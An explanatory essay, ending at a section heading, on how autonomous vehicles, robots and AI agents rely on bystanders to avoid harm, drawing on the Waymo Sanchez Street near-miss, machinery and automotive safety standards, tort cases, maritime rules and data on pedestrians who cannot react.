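# Designing AI agents for bystanders who will not move out of the way

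## When safety depends on other people getting out of the way

Driverless cars, delivery robots and AI programs that send email or screen job applications all act among people who did not ask for them. They often do no harm partly because those people react. A pedestrian steps back onto the kerb, for example, or an applicant spots a mistake in a rejection letter and complains. But a small child may not see the car, and an applicant may never learn that software read the application. A system that is safe only when people react is dangerous to anyone who doesn't, and an ordinary safety record may not show that danger.

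On 28 August 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. A driverless Waymo taxi had stopped at a stop sign and, by Fisher's account, began moving into the intersection just as she stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between the car and the child. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Fisher recalled the car displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. Waymo disputes his account, saying that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before Fisher pushed the stroller in front of it.

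The two accounts differ over the order of two events that may have been a second apart, and the result (an unhurt child, a stationary car, 13 feet of road) fits both. If Waymo is right, Fisher's dash changed nothing. If Fisher is right, the car might still have stopped in time without him, but the outcome alone cannot show whether it would have, because he intervened, as any parent would. The car's data could settle which event came first. But if the stroller did come first, the data could not show whether the car would have stopped in time anyway, which is what matters to a parent. Finding that out would require rerunning the scene with nobody stepping in.

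Some cases are easier to interpret. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and still hit a student who had crossed quickly between two stopped vehicles. We can learn something about the car's braking from that outcome.

Public records still tend to sort events by outcome. *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the AI incident database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), labels the Sanchez Street event a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no actual harm occurred. That rule is reasonable for a database, but it means that if Fisher did save his daughter, his success kept the event out of the more serious category.

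### Agents, principals and bystanders

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. A walking robot often meets that test, while a rock hardly ever does. They also use the word in a second sense, from the economics of delegation, where a principal hands over a task and an agent takes it on. A Waymo robotaxi is an agent in both senses. Its principals are Waymo, which operates it, and to a lesser extent the passenger, who chooses the destination.

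A bystander is someone affected by an agent's action who neither runs the agent nor asked it to act. Fisher and his daughter were bystanders, but the passenger in the car, who separately reported the incident to Waymo, was not.

Robotics researchers began studying bystanders rather late. *The Forgotten in HRI*, a 2020 workshop proposal by Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Sirkin and colleagues, pointed out that research on human-robot interaction had mostly studied people using robots in laboratories. It asked the field to include people who find themselves near a robot without seeking it out, an "often-forgotten group" it named incidentally copresent persons, or InCoPs. These people are the main public for many robots. Most of the people a sidewalk robot meets, for example, are non-users who simply "happen to be there" (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*). The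 robots can also be large. Pennsylvania allows delivery robots weighing up to 500 pounds (227 kg) before loading to travel on pedestrian paths at up to 12 mph.

*How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) finds that research still concentrates on active users. The paper's survey asked 345 people in Germany and Japan whether they would accept autonomous cleaning robots in their city, and average answers were fairly positive, at 5.7 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale. But respondents were looking at a picture of a robot, so the survey did not test whether they could get out of its way.

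"Bystander" is also a broader term than "incidentally copresent person" (InCoP). An InCoP shares a room or a street with the machine and can, at least in principle, see it coming. "Bystander" also includes someone whose job application a program rejects, who may live in another city and never know the program existed.

### What avoiding harm involves

Avoidance is whatever a bystander does to escape harm, such as jumping back or filing an appeal. It works only if the person notices the agent, understands what it is about to do, can do something about it, and acts in time. When the threat is a decision rather than a moving object, someone who can change the decision must also listen to the person.

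People on a busy street may not pay attention to a robot, even one built to attract it. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a robot resembling a delivery robot on the street for nine days across three locations. They staged it getting stuck in front of confusing obstacles and gave it a pair of lenses that flipped open to invite passers-by to look inside and help. In the first days, most people walked past without paying it much attention. The researchers added a flagpole that waved and pointed, saw no significant increase in engagement, and then tried a two-note beep. This is only indirect evidence about how people respond to danger, since a stationary robot threatens nobody and people may have seen it and chosen to walk on.

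People who notice a machine may still misread it. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed two models of cleaning robot for six hours in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot halts in the path of a couple and of a mother with her child, and everyone stops. For a few seconds nothing shows whether the robot is letting them pass or is stuck. The pedestrians start to walk around it, but the robot then sets off into the new path of the mother and child, and she has to pull the child past almost at a run. In another clip, a robot heads for a gap in a café queue. The people there move apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles. One of them widens the gap, and the robot then turns and goes around them instead, so a third person has to move.

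Nobody was hurt in these clips, and the researchers observed that the robots got around the airport without colliding with anyone. They chose the clips to show trouble and say the robots moved without problems much of the time, so the footage can't show how often problems occur. It does show who did the adjusting. Brown and colleagues note that companies present delivery robots as fully autonomous, while studies repeatedly find other people doing "accommodation work" around them, clearing space and changing course. Both the robots and the passengers helped avoid collisions, and a count of zero doesn't show how much each contributed.

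The same clips show that understanding is separate from the two steps that follow it. The mother could walk fast and had a hand free for the child. A wheelchair user who meets a robot parked on the only ramp off the road may understand the situation completely and have nowhere to go. Once the toddler on Sanchez Street was on the ground, she could do nothing in the time available, whatever she had noticed, and her father did all the avoiding for her.

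Her father's trouble with the signal shows how the steps interact. He saw the car's yield signal but could not tell whether to believe it, and checking would have used up the time he needed to act. Waymo maintained that the car operated safely but said it was still working on how its cars communicate their movements to pedestrians. Better signals would help people like Fisher, but they would not have helped his daughter, who needed the car to stop.

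For decisions, the sequence is slower but no easier. Korinek and Balwit give the example of Ted, a developer who builds a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the data to make it fair. The program picks up race anyway from names, addresses and schools, and makes biased choices. To escape the harm, a rejected applicant would first have to suspect that something other than her qualifications decided the matter, which is hard to do from a single rejection. She would then need some idea of how the program works, a way to object, and enough time before the job goes to someone else. Finally, someone with authority over the decision would have to read her objection and act on it. Fisher and his wife, who reported their incident to several offices, including the mayor's, at least knew exactly what had happened and which company to name.

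### The arithmetic of relying on avoidance

A simple formula separates what the machine contributes from what people contribute:

harm rate = *e* × (1 − *a*)

Here *e* is the rate of dangerous encounters, those that would end in harm if the person did nothing, and *a* is the chance that the person avoids the harm, with or without help from someone nearby. If *e* is zero, nobody needs to move, but the harm rate can be tiny even when *e* is large if *a* is close to 1.

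Leaving luck aside, *a* is the chance of noticing, times the chance of understanding after noticing, and so on through the steps of avoidance. Someone who manages each of the four physical steps 99.75% of the time will avoid harm 99% of the time. If the same person can act in time only 20% of the time, that one weak step lowers their chance of avoiding harm to about 20% and moves them from the first group to the second.

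Suppose, using invented numbers, that one encounter in 1,000 is dangerous, that 98% of people avoid harm 99% of the time, and that the other 2% avoid it 20% of the time. A million encounters would then give these results.

| Group | Dangerous encounters | Chance of avoiding harm | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of people | 980 | 99% | 9.8 |
| 2% of people | 20 | 20% | 16 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 97.4% | 25.8 |

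About 26 people come to harm, and 16 of them belong to the 2%. The risk per encounter is 1 in 100,000 for most people and 1 in 1,250 for the minority, which is 80 times higher. The overall risk, roughly 1 in 39,000, describes neither group and does not show that more than 60% of the harm falls on the 2%.

Two machines can also have the same average while creating danger at very different rates. A second machine might create a dangerous encounter only once in 39,000, among people who never avoid anything, and have the same record as the first. Among people who cannot react at all, the second would still cause about 26 harms per million encounters, while the first would cause 1,000. If the first machine moves unchanged to a street where 20% of the people belong to the slower group, its harms rise from 26 to 168 per million.

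The formula also helps compare remedies. Suppose a louder warning sound raises the majority's chance of avoiding harm from 99% to 99.9% and does nothing for the minority. Total harms fall by about a third, from 26 to 17, but all 16 of the minority's harms remain. Halving *e* instead reduces the total to 13 and halves the risk for everybody.

The example gives both groups the same *e*, but in practice it could be higher or lower for one of them. A person who falls or walks slowly spends longer in the road and probably meets more danger, while children would meet less danger from a machine that gives them extra room. A bigger practical difficulty is that *e* is hard to observe. Harms leave records, but usually nobody records a pedestrian sidestepping a robot without breaking stride.

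Relying on other people is not always a fault. Pedestrians constantly adjust to one another, and Brown and colleagues describe this mutual adjustment as what lets crowds flow at all. The problem in the airport they studied was that the adjustment was mostly one-sided. Reliance becomes a safety problem when some of the people nearby can't do what is needed to avoid harm.

### Aligned with the operator, or with everyone

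AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. Korinek and Balwit object that this doesn't specify which people. They call a system directly aligned when its goals are consistent with those of its operator, whatever costs it imposes on others, and socially aligned when its goals are consistent with the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ in how they treat externalities, the economic term for costs to people outside the arrangement.

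Ted's résumé program is their example of a failure of direct alignment, since Ted wanted to avoid bias but the program was biased anyway. Their example of a social failure is Mark's recommendation system, which does exactly what he asked by keeping users engaged on a social network. Mark learns that it is also sharply increasing political polarisation, and he leaves it running.

Bystanders can suffer from direct failures as well as social ones. Ted's failure was direct, and the people who lost out were the applicants. The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Ted needs a better program and has every reason to want one, but Mark has to be given a reason to care. Korinek and Balwit look to governance to provide one, and they use the term to cover social norms, laws, markets and the way systems are built.

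They also concede that full social alignment is unattainable in practice, since it would require a complete ranking of outcomes for society as a whole. Only a partial ranking is available, covering the comparisons on which society has a settled view. That may be enough for many decisions that affect bystanders. Hardly anyone would dispute that a taxi should arrive a few seconds late if the alternative is a serious risk to a child. But a partial ranking could easily leave open how many travellers' detours a cleaner airport floor is worth.

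The two kinds of alignment largely coincide for serious and visible harm, because operators do not want their machines to hurt anyone. Waymo, for example, has nothing to gain from hitting a toddler and a great deal to lose. The overlap is smaller where the harm is small, spread over many people, or hard to trace, as with a blocked sidewalk or an unexplained rejection. Even where the operator and the public both want fewer injuries, their interests can differ over how to prevent them. An operator can get a low harm rate by reducing *e*, which takes engineering effort and perhaps makes trips slower. Or it can leave *e* unchanged and rely on a high *a*, which requires almost nothing of the operator because the burden falls on the people who step aside, hurry their children along or write the letter of complaint.

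## How safety standards and the law treat a person's ability to avoid harm

Many of the methods engineers use to deal with human error come from factories. Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese engineer who worked on Toyota's production system, introduced poka-yoke, or mistake-proofing. For example, a part may fit its fixture only the right way round, or a sensor may stop the line when a worker skips a step. Many automatic cars use the same idea and will not shift out of park until the driver presses the brake.

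Error-tolerant design assumes that some mistakes will happen anyway and limits the harm they do. For example, a deleted file goes to a trash can, where its owner can recover it, and a program asks "Are you sure?" before doing something drastic. If that question appears too often, people learn to click yes without reading it.

In 1995 William Hyman argued in a trade magazine for medical-device makers that the issue was "use error" rather than "user error". If an infusion pump's display leads nurses to enter the wrong dose, the manufacturer can fix the display, whereas blaming the nurse leaves the problem in place. Standards for medical devices have since adopted the term "use error".

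Most of this work protects the person at the controls or that person's work. The "Are you sure?" box appears on the user's screen even when somebody else will bear the consequences. A recruiter can retrieve a deleted job application from the trash, but the applicant can't. The brake interlock, however, protects a child behind the car as well as the driver, and the child doesn't have to know it exists. So the protections that carry over to bystanders are mostly those that work without their help. Hyman's change of attitude also carries over. If pedestrians keep taking a robot's stop as an invitation to pass, as the mother in the airport footage did, a designer can treat that as a fault in the robot.

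### Remove the hazard, then guard it, then warn

ISO 12100, the general international standard for safe machinery, puts protective measures in a fixed order. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft of the standard's second edition, lists three steps. Designers first remove or reduce the hazard, perhaps by making a moving part lighter or slower. If that isn't enough, they add guards and protective devices, such as a fence or a light curtain (beams that stop the machine when something interrupts them). They turn to signs, warnings and the instruction handbook last.

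The steps are ordered by reliability. A hazard that has been removed needs no further attention, whereas guards can fail, workers can bypass them, and people may not follow instructions. ISO therefore forbids designers to substitute a warning for either of the first two steps. Designers also may not rely on the training, experience or ability of the people exposed where a technical measure is practicable.

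IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, uses a paper-cutting guillotine as an example. Its designers can't weaken the knife without spoiling the machine, and they can't keep the operator away from it because she has to line up the paper exactly where the knife falls. They enclose every other side and give her a two-hand control, which keeps her hands out of the way during the cut. This control protects only the operator, so the machine also needs a light curtain that overrides it and interrupts the cut immediately if a colleague reaches in, even one who is careless, distracted or new to the job.

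ISO 12100 requires designers to consider everyone whose exposure they can reasonably foresee, including bystanders such as visitors and children who know very little about the machine. Designers also must not infer a low risk from an empty accident record. This rule is useful because people may have prevented accidents by stepping around the machine. Other parts of the standard fit bystanders less well. The draft lists the behaviour of children and disabled people under a heading about operator behaviour and foreseeable misuse, although a child who walks past a machine isn't misusing it. It also calls the last of the three steps "information for use", meaning information for the user, but a pedestrian who meets a delivery robot hasn't read its handbook. Lights and sounds on the robot may still help, but the designer has to reduce most of the risk in the first two steps.

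### Credit for avoidance in cars

Despite this order of measures, ISO 12100 also has designers include people's chance of escape when they estimate a risk. Designers consider how quickly the harm would arrive, whether people would be aware of it, how agile they are and whether they have somewhere to go. This chance is close to *a* in the harm-rate formula, the chance that a person avoids the harm. In some standards, a high chance of escape lets the manufacturer build to a lower requirement.

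The best-known case is ISO 26262, which deals with faults in the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous event that a fault could cause by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, which includes death. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability runs from C0, "controllable in general", to C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable".

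The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most demanding design, analysis and testing. Events below level A need only ordinary quality management. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for the lookup table, which is to add the three ratings if none of them is zero. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, so changing the controllability rating by one step changes the level by one.

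A hypothetical fault makes a delivery van lurch forward while it waits at a pedestrian crossing. The engineers rate the severity S3 because someone could die, and the exposure E4 because vans wait at crossings on almost every trip. The required level then depends only on how many people they expect to escape.

| Controllability | People able to avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C3 | Fewer than 90% | D |
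| C2 | 90% to 99% | C |
| C1 | 99% or more | B |

Optimistic assumptions about how well drivers and pedestrians can avoid harm can thus lower the requirement by two levels, although the van would hit just as hard if someone failed to move. The percentages come from a guidance annex that leaves much to judgement. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that the guidance for C2 doesn't specify which drivers the 90% refers to or define the word "usually", which it also uses.

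Sources also differ on whose reactions count. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, quotes the 2011 edition as referring to "the timely reactions of the persons involved", who can include people near the outside of the vehicle. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives the same reading for the 2018 edition. Many engineers nevertheless think only of the driver. *On the Application of ISO 26262* describes controllability as the ability of an average driver with standard training, and Electronic Design calls it control "by the driver", though it acknowledges in an endnote that passengers and people outside may count.

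A manufacturer can get credit for agile pedestrians only under the wider reading. This may matter little in an ordinary car, where the driver has most of the control, but it could decide the rating of a driverless car.

NHTSA faced this problem when it assessed systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane. It found no clear guidance in the standard for highly automated vehicles. Some designs had no steering wheel or pedals, and no regulation required another system that could catch the failure, so the analysts chose C3 for vehicles that don't rely on a driver. For a fault that lets the car drift out of its lane, they required level B when an attentive driver was supervising and level D when the driver was inattentive or absent.

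*On the Application of ISO 26262* also predicts that controllability will rise to C3 in most automated vehicles. Electronic Design's conclusion that every safety-related component would then need level D is too strong, because a fault that can cause only light injuries gets no more than level B even at C3. But the general direction is encouraging for bystanders, because when engineers can no longer count on a driver, the conservative response is to make the vehicle more dependable.

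*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes supplementing controllability with two quantities. "Transferability" is the car's ability to hand over to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate the car's movements before they have to commit to their own. The paper describes predictability as shifting part of the focus "from the absent driver to surrounding humans".

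Predictability is worth measuring because a car is safer for most people when they can anticipate its movements. The risk is that people will use predictability to justify accepting a less dependable car. Shinde and colleagues divide observers into pedestrians, cyclists, car drivers and professional truck drivers. A single score for pedestrians could combine results for an adult who interprets the car's braking perfectly and a toddler who doesn't look at the car.

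They also propose a way to check for this. They compare the backup capability claimed for a design with what the car can achieve in a particular scene, where a parked truck may be blocking the shoulder it was supposed to stop on. If the evidence falls one class short of the claim, they would require more testing, a qualified claim or a narrower area of operation. Engineers could check claims about bystanders in the same way, by comparing the ability to avoid harm that a design assumes with what people outside a particular school or care home can manage.

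*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability "potentially problematic" for uncrewed vehicles and notes that ISO 26262 defines a hazard as something caused by malfunctioning behaviour. A car that pulls out because its planner predicts that a pedestrian will wait may be working exactly as designed. Such cases fall under a companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers the safety of the intended functionality. A manufacturer could therefore build every component to ISO 26262's level D and still sell a car that depends on people moving aside.

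### Credit for avoidance in factories

ISO 13849-1 gives a similar credit for the control systems that perform safety functions on machines, such as the light curtain on the guillotine. Designers judge whether the injury would be slight (S1) or serious (S2), whether exposure is rare (F1) or frequent (F2), and whether avoiding the harm is possible under specific conditions (P1) or scarcely possible (P2). Their answers determine the required performance level, from a to e, with e the strictest. In the chart that Certifico, a publisher of technical compliance material, reproduces, choosing P1 over P2 always lowers the requirement by one level.

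IFA rates the guillotine S2, F2 and P2. The P2 rating reflects that the operator has virtually no chance of pulling her hands out from under a falling knife. Together, these ratings require level e. If the knife moved slowly enough to justify P1, the requirement would drop to level d.

Credit for a person's ability to avoid harm can lower the required level from e to d. At level e, the safety function's rate of dangerous failure must be below one in 10 million per hour. At level d, it must be below one in a million per hour, so the permitted rate is up to ten times as high.

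Suppose each failure endangers one person and both machines fail at the highest permitted rate, so the level d machine fails ten times as often as the level e machine. Someone who escapes 90% of the time then faces the same risk from the level d machine as someone who never escapes faces from the level e machine, so the credit is fair to her. A person who can't escape at all faces ten times as much risk from the level d machine as from the level e machine.

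Under the 2023 edition, designers grade five factors, including how fast a dangerous situation develops, and combine the grades to reach P1 or P2, according to IBF Solutions, which sells risk-assessment software. This should make it harder to pick P1 on a hunch, but the result is still a single answer for everyone near the machine. The previous edition keeps its legal standing in the EU until 15 May 2027, so manufacturers have some time to adapt.

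### Whether the credit is justified

A serious argument for giving credit for people's ability to avoid harm is that engineering effort is limited. If every potentially fatal fault required the strictest level, the levels would no longer help anyone decide where to focus that effort. People do brake and step aside, and ignoring this would overstate some risks and draw effort away from others. Credit also gives manufacturers a reason to make machines easier to escape, with slower starts and clearer movements.

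But a single rating covers people with very different abilities to avoid harm. In the example of the lurching van, 99.5% of the people in front of it might escape 99.9% of the time, while the other 0.5% escape only 20% of the time. On average, 99.5% of people would avoid the harm, which qualifies as C1 and gives level B. But in 1,000 such lurches, the van would hit about one person from the large group and four from the small one. Rated on its own, the small group would be C3 and call for level D.

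Engineers could rate each hazard for the least able group they can reasonably expect to be present. ISO 12100 partly supports this approach, since it includes children and other members of the public among the people designers should consider. For a vehicle that uses ordinary streets, engineers usually could not lower the risk rating by assuming that pedestrians are agile enough to avoid harm, but they could still lower it based on the ability of a trained operator at the controls to do so.

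This would cost money, and it is still hard to say how rare a group must be before a designer may leave it out. It is reasonable to demand that any car stop for a child who has fallen on a crossing, but less obvious what a designer owes to someone asleep on a motorway at night. The standards give no figure, and much depends on what counts as "reasonably foreseeable".

The same phrase is central to IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions that automated vehicles make about other road users. These assumptions are necessary because a car that allowed for every physically possible movement by everyone nearby could hardly move. Shinde and colleagues describe the standard as formalising the assumptions, including those about what others may foreseeably do, in the models that make safety-related driving decisions. Developers must consider quantities such as another road user's top speed, hardest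 braking and response time, but the standard leaves the numerical values to them and to regulators. Formal safety models such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety need these kinds of assumptions to calculate safe distances.

Some of these assumptions protect people who don't react. If a car assumes that a pedestrian at the kerb may step out at a brisk pace, it will slow down whether or not she has seen it. Other assumptions rely on the person reacting. Suppose a car turns across the path of a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second, and its planner assumes that she will respond within 2 seconds and then brake at 2 metres per second squared. On that assumption, she should stop within about 16 metres and 4.5 seconds. If she never notices the car, she will have travelled 22.5 metres in that time and still be moving. When the assumption is written down, a regulator or a disability group can ask where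 the 2 seconds came from, though the figure may still be wrong for her.

### What the courts expect

Courts have dealt with people and animals that could not get out of the way for much longer than engineers have rated the ability to avoid harm. In the English case *Butterfield v Forrester* (1809), a man rode fast into a pole that the defendant had left across a road in Derby. He lost because he could have seen the pole if he had taken ordinary care. This defence, called contributory negligence, defeated the whole claim, however careless the defendant had been.

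*Davies v Mann* (1842) limited the rule that plaintiffs could not recover damages if their own carelessness contributed to the harm. The plaintiff had tied his donkey's forefeet together and left it to graze on a public road. The defendant's wagon came down the road at a "smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses, and killed the donkey. The owner had arguably been careless, but the court held the defendant liable because his driver could have avoided the donkey by taking proper care. Baron Parke, one of the judges, observed that otherwise a man might justify driving over goods left on the highway, or over someone lying asleep there.

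The wagon driver's duty mattered more because the donkey could not move. Lawyers later drew from the case the "last opportunity" or "last clear chance" rule, under which the party with the final chance to prevent the accident bore the loss. The rule helped victims who could not move, but a pedestrian who missed a final chance to jump clear might recover nothing.

England dropped this all-or-nothing approach with the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, which lets courts reduce damages according to the victim's share of responsibility. Most American states now divide responsibility similarly. A few places, including Maryland and Virginia, kept the older rule into this century. Washington, DC, relaxed it for pedestrians and cyclists in 2016.

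The most important case for people who can't see a hazard is *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965). Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and laid a long-handled hammer across the approach to it, with one end raised. A sighted person would have noticed the hammer. Haley, who was blind, was walking to work alone when his white stick passed over the handle. He tripped, and the fall left him deaf.

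The lower courts sided with the Board because the hammer was an adequate warning for people with ordinary sight. The House of Lords disagreed. Around one person in 500 was blind, and blind people often walked alone in the city, so the Board should have foreseen that one might come along. It could have protected him cheaply, since the Post Office already put light fences around similar works.

Under ISO 26262, a hazard that injured every blind pedestrian and nobody else would fall well within C1, because 99.8% of people would avoid it. The Lords considered the same proportion but concluded that the Board owed blind pedestrians a duty. The Board did not have to guard against everything, only to take reasonable care towards blind people who were themselves taking reasonable care. A fence was also cheap, which made the case easier than many that a car designer will meet.

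Courts generally compare a child's conduct with what they would expect of an ordinary child of the same age, and very young children can't be negligent at all. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, sets the cutoff at age five. Under that rule, the toddler on Sanchez Street could not have been at fault, whatever she did in the crosswalk.

For older children, the answer depends on the circumstances. In *Gough v Thorne* (1966), a lorry driver stopped for a 13-year-old girl, held out an arm to warn the traffic and beckoned her across. A car came through the gap beside the lorry and hit her. The trial judge held her one-third to blame for not checking beyond the lorry, but the Court of Appeal held that she was not to blame. It thought a careful adult might have paused to look, but that one could not expect this of a girl who had just been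 told to cross. Driverless cars that display a message to pedestrians put them in a rather similar position to the girl's.

Judges can disagree widely about how to divide the blame. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl in Scotland stepped out from behind her school minibus into the path of a car travelling at about 50 mph. The driver had seen the bus but had not slowed down. The first court put 90% of the responsibility on the girl, an appeal court reduced her share to 70%, and the UK Supreme Court, by three votes to two, reduced it to 50%. Her failure to avoid the car therefore halved her compensation, even though the driver had brought the danger.

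Under a 1985 French statute known as the *loi Badinter*, a pedestrian or cyclist injured by a motor vehicle receives compensation even if ordinary carelessness on their part contributed to the accident. The insurer can refuse only if the victim's fault was inexcusable and was the sole cause of the accident. For the groups least able to avoid a car, which the statute identifies as people under 16, over 70 or severely disabled, the insurer must pay even then, unless the victim deliberately sought the harm.

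Compensation comes only after an injury, and only if someone can identify whom to claim against. A company that expects to pay for injuries to blind pedestrians and small children has a reason to build machines that don't hit them, but if those injuries are rare, paying may be cheaper. A design standard can prevent the first injury, so it matters that the standards in some respects demand less protection for such people than the courts do.

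### Ships that cannot turn and civilians who cannot leave

Under Rule 18 of the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, the duty to keep clear falls on the vessel that can manoeuvre more easily. A power-driven vessel must ordinarily keep clear of one that is "not under command", which means an exceptional circumstance, such as engine failure, has left it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require and so unable to get out of the way. It must also keep clear of sailing vessels, boats engaged in fishing and vessels whose work restricts their movement.

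Under Rule 17, the vessel that has priority must at first hold its course and speed, so that the other vessel (the give-way vessel) knows what to expect. Once it is clear that the give-way vessel isn't taking proper action, the vessel with priority may manoeuvre to avoid a collision. If the two get so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone, the vessel with priority must do whatever will best help to avoid one. None of this relieves the give-way vessel of its duty to keep clear.

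Sailors sensibly have a backup if a give-way vessel fails to give way, but no captain may plan on it. A car designer could apply the same principle by treating a pedestrian's jump out of the way as a backup that the design doesn't rely on.

Rule 18 depends on signals. A vessel not under command shows two red lights, one above the other, at night and two black balls by day, and a trained officer on the other vessel is supposed to recognise them. People on a street carry no such lights. A driver can see a white cane but not deafness, confusion or exhaustion, so a car that gave way only to people who were visibly unable to move would miss many of them. Applying Rule 18 to the street therefore requires the machine to give way by default.

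The law of war addresses another kind of avoidance, where an attacker warns people to leave. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Civilians who ignore a warning and stay are still civilians, and they lose their protection from attack only if, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting. The attacker must still take precautions to spare them and count them when judging whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Lawyers disagree about how these rules apply to people who stay on purpose to shield a military target.

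The law of armed conflict sets a minimum for extreme conditions, and it tolerates civilian deaths that no one would accept from a taxi or a delivery robot. Even so, it gives a warning less weight than a machine designer might be tempted to. An attacker who warns civilians still has to meet its other duties towards them. Many of those who stay behind are old, ill or looking after someone who can't travel, and they may have heard and believed the warning.

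## People who cannot avoid a machine, and what has happened to them

Avoiding a moving machine takes several abilities, and researchers have measured most of them separately, usually with ordinary cars. A blind person may not notice an electric car, a seven-year-old may see it but misjudge its speed, and an 80-year-old may judge its speed correctly but not get out of the way in time.

### Noticing a car and judging its speed

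Blind pedestrians rely on hearing, and electric cars are quiet at low speed. Using British casualty records for 2013 to 2017, Edwards, Moore and Higgins (2024) found that electric and hybrid cars injured about 5.2 pedestrians per 100 million miles, compared with 2.4 for petrol and diesel cars. The figures cover all pedestrians, not only blind ones, and differences in who drove the cars may explain part of the gap. Zia Wadud of the University of Leeds later looked at data from 2019 to 2023 and found no such gap for fully electric cars. By then, European rules had begun to require new electric models to make an artificial sound.

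The US standard requires a sound at speeds up to 30 km/h (19 mph), including while the car waits in traffic. The European rule doesn't require one from a stationary car, so a blind person at a crossing may not know that a car is there. She also can't see the display a driverless car uses to signal that it is yielding.

Most children can see a car perfectly well but have trouble seeing how fast it is coming. For someone standing in its path, the main visual sign of approach is looming, the growth of the car's image in the eye. If a car of width *w* is travelling at speed *v* and will arrive in *T* seconds, its image grows at a rate of roughly

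*w* / (*v* × *T*²)

Speed is in the denominator because, of two cars that are both five seconds away, the faster one is further off and looks smaller. The image of a car 1.8 metres wide grows by about 0.46 degrees per second if the car is five seconds away at 20 mph, but by only 0.23 degrees per second at 40 mph, so the faster, more dangerous car looks more like a parked one.

Wann, Poulter and Purcell (2011) tested more than 100 primary-school children, along with adults, to find the slowest growth in a car's image that they could detect. From the results they calculated that adults could judge a car five seconds away at speeds up to about 50 mph, whereas children became unreliable above about 20 mph. The children were looking at images, not crossing a road, so the tests don't show how often a child would step out. But they suggest that a child who looks both ways, as advised, can look straight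 at a car doing 30 mph and not see that it is moving.

### Getting out of the road in time

British engineers have traditionally timed pedestrian crossings for people who walk at 1.2 metres per second. Asher, Aresu and colleagues (2012) compared this speed with walking tests from a health survey of 3,145 people in England aged 65 and over. The men averaged 0.9 metres per second and the women 0.8, and more than 80% of the men and 90% of the women walked slower than 1.2. They were walking indoors at their usual pace, so many could probably hurry if they had to. On a road 10 metres wide, someone walking at 0.8 metres per second takes about four seconds longer to cross than someone walking at 1.2, and a car at 30 mph covers 56 metres in that time.

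Wheelchair users often depend on a single ramp to get off the road. Kraemer and Benton (2015) estimated that pedestrians in wheelchairs die in US road crashes at a rate 36% higher than pedestrians in general. They combined the federal crash database with news reports because each source missed many of the deaths. In about three-quarters of the crashes, they found no sign that the driver had braked or swerved.

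Alcohol can affect every step at once. About three in ten pedestrians who die on US roads have blood alcohol above the legal limit for drivers. Cars will therefore regularly meet impaired pedestrians at night, though the figure doesn't show how much each drink raises the risk, since nobody counts the drunk people who walk home safely. Some impaired pedestrians fall, and a person lying on a dark road is hard to see and may be unable to move.

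People over 65 alone make up nearly one in five Americans. Most of them can avoid most cars, but on many streets the share of people who would struggle to avoid one is probably well above the 2% in the invented example at the start.

### What speed does to the person

Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier research on how a pedestrian's chance of dying rises with the speed of impact. They estimated a risk of 5% at 30 km/h (19 mph), 10% at 37 km/h (23 mph), 50% at 59 km/h (37 mph) and 90% at 80 km/h (50 mph).

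These are averages, and the risk varies greatly with age. Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph runs about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. Older people are also slower to leave the road. The shape of the vehicle matters too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that at 27 mph a typical pickup was about twice as likely as a typical car to cause serious injuries.

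Speed also affects whether a car hits someone at all. Suppose a person is standing 20 metres ahead and doesn't move. The car takes one second to start braking and then slows at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Initial speed | What happens | Approximate risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | Stops 5 metres short | None |
| 30 mph | Hits the person at 21 mph | 5% to 10% |
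| 40 mph | Hits the person at 38 mph | Just over 50% |

At 40 mph the car has hardly begun to brake when it reaches the person. A slower car also lowers the harm rate in the formula, because it creates fewer dangerous encounters (a lower *e*) and gives people more time to avoid the ones that remain (a higher *a*). The collisions that still happen are less deadly too, but the formula doesn't reflect this because it weights every harm equally.

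### Roads that allow for mistakes

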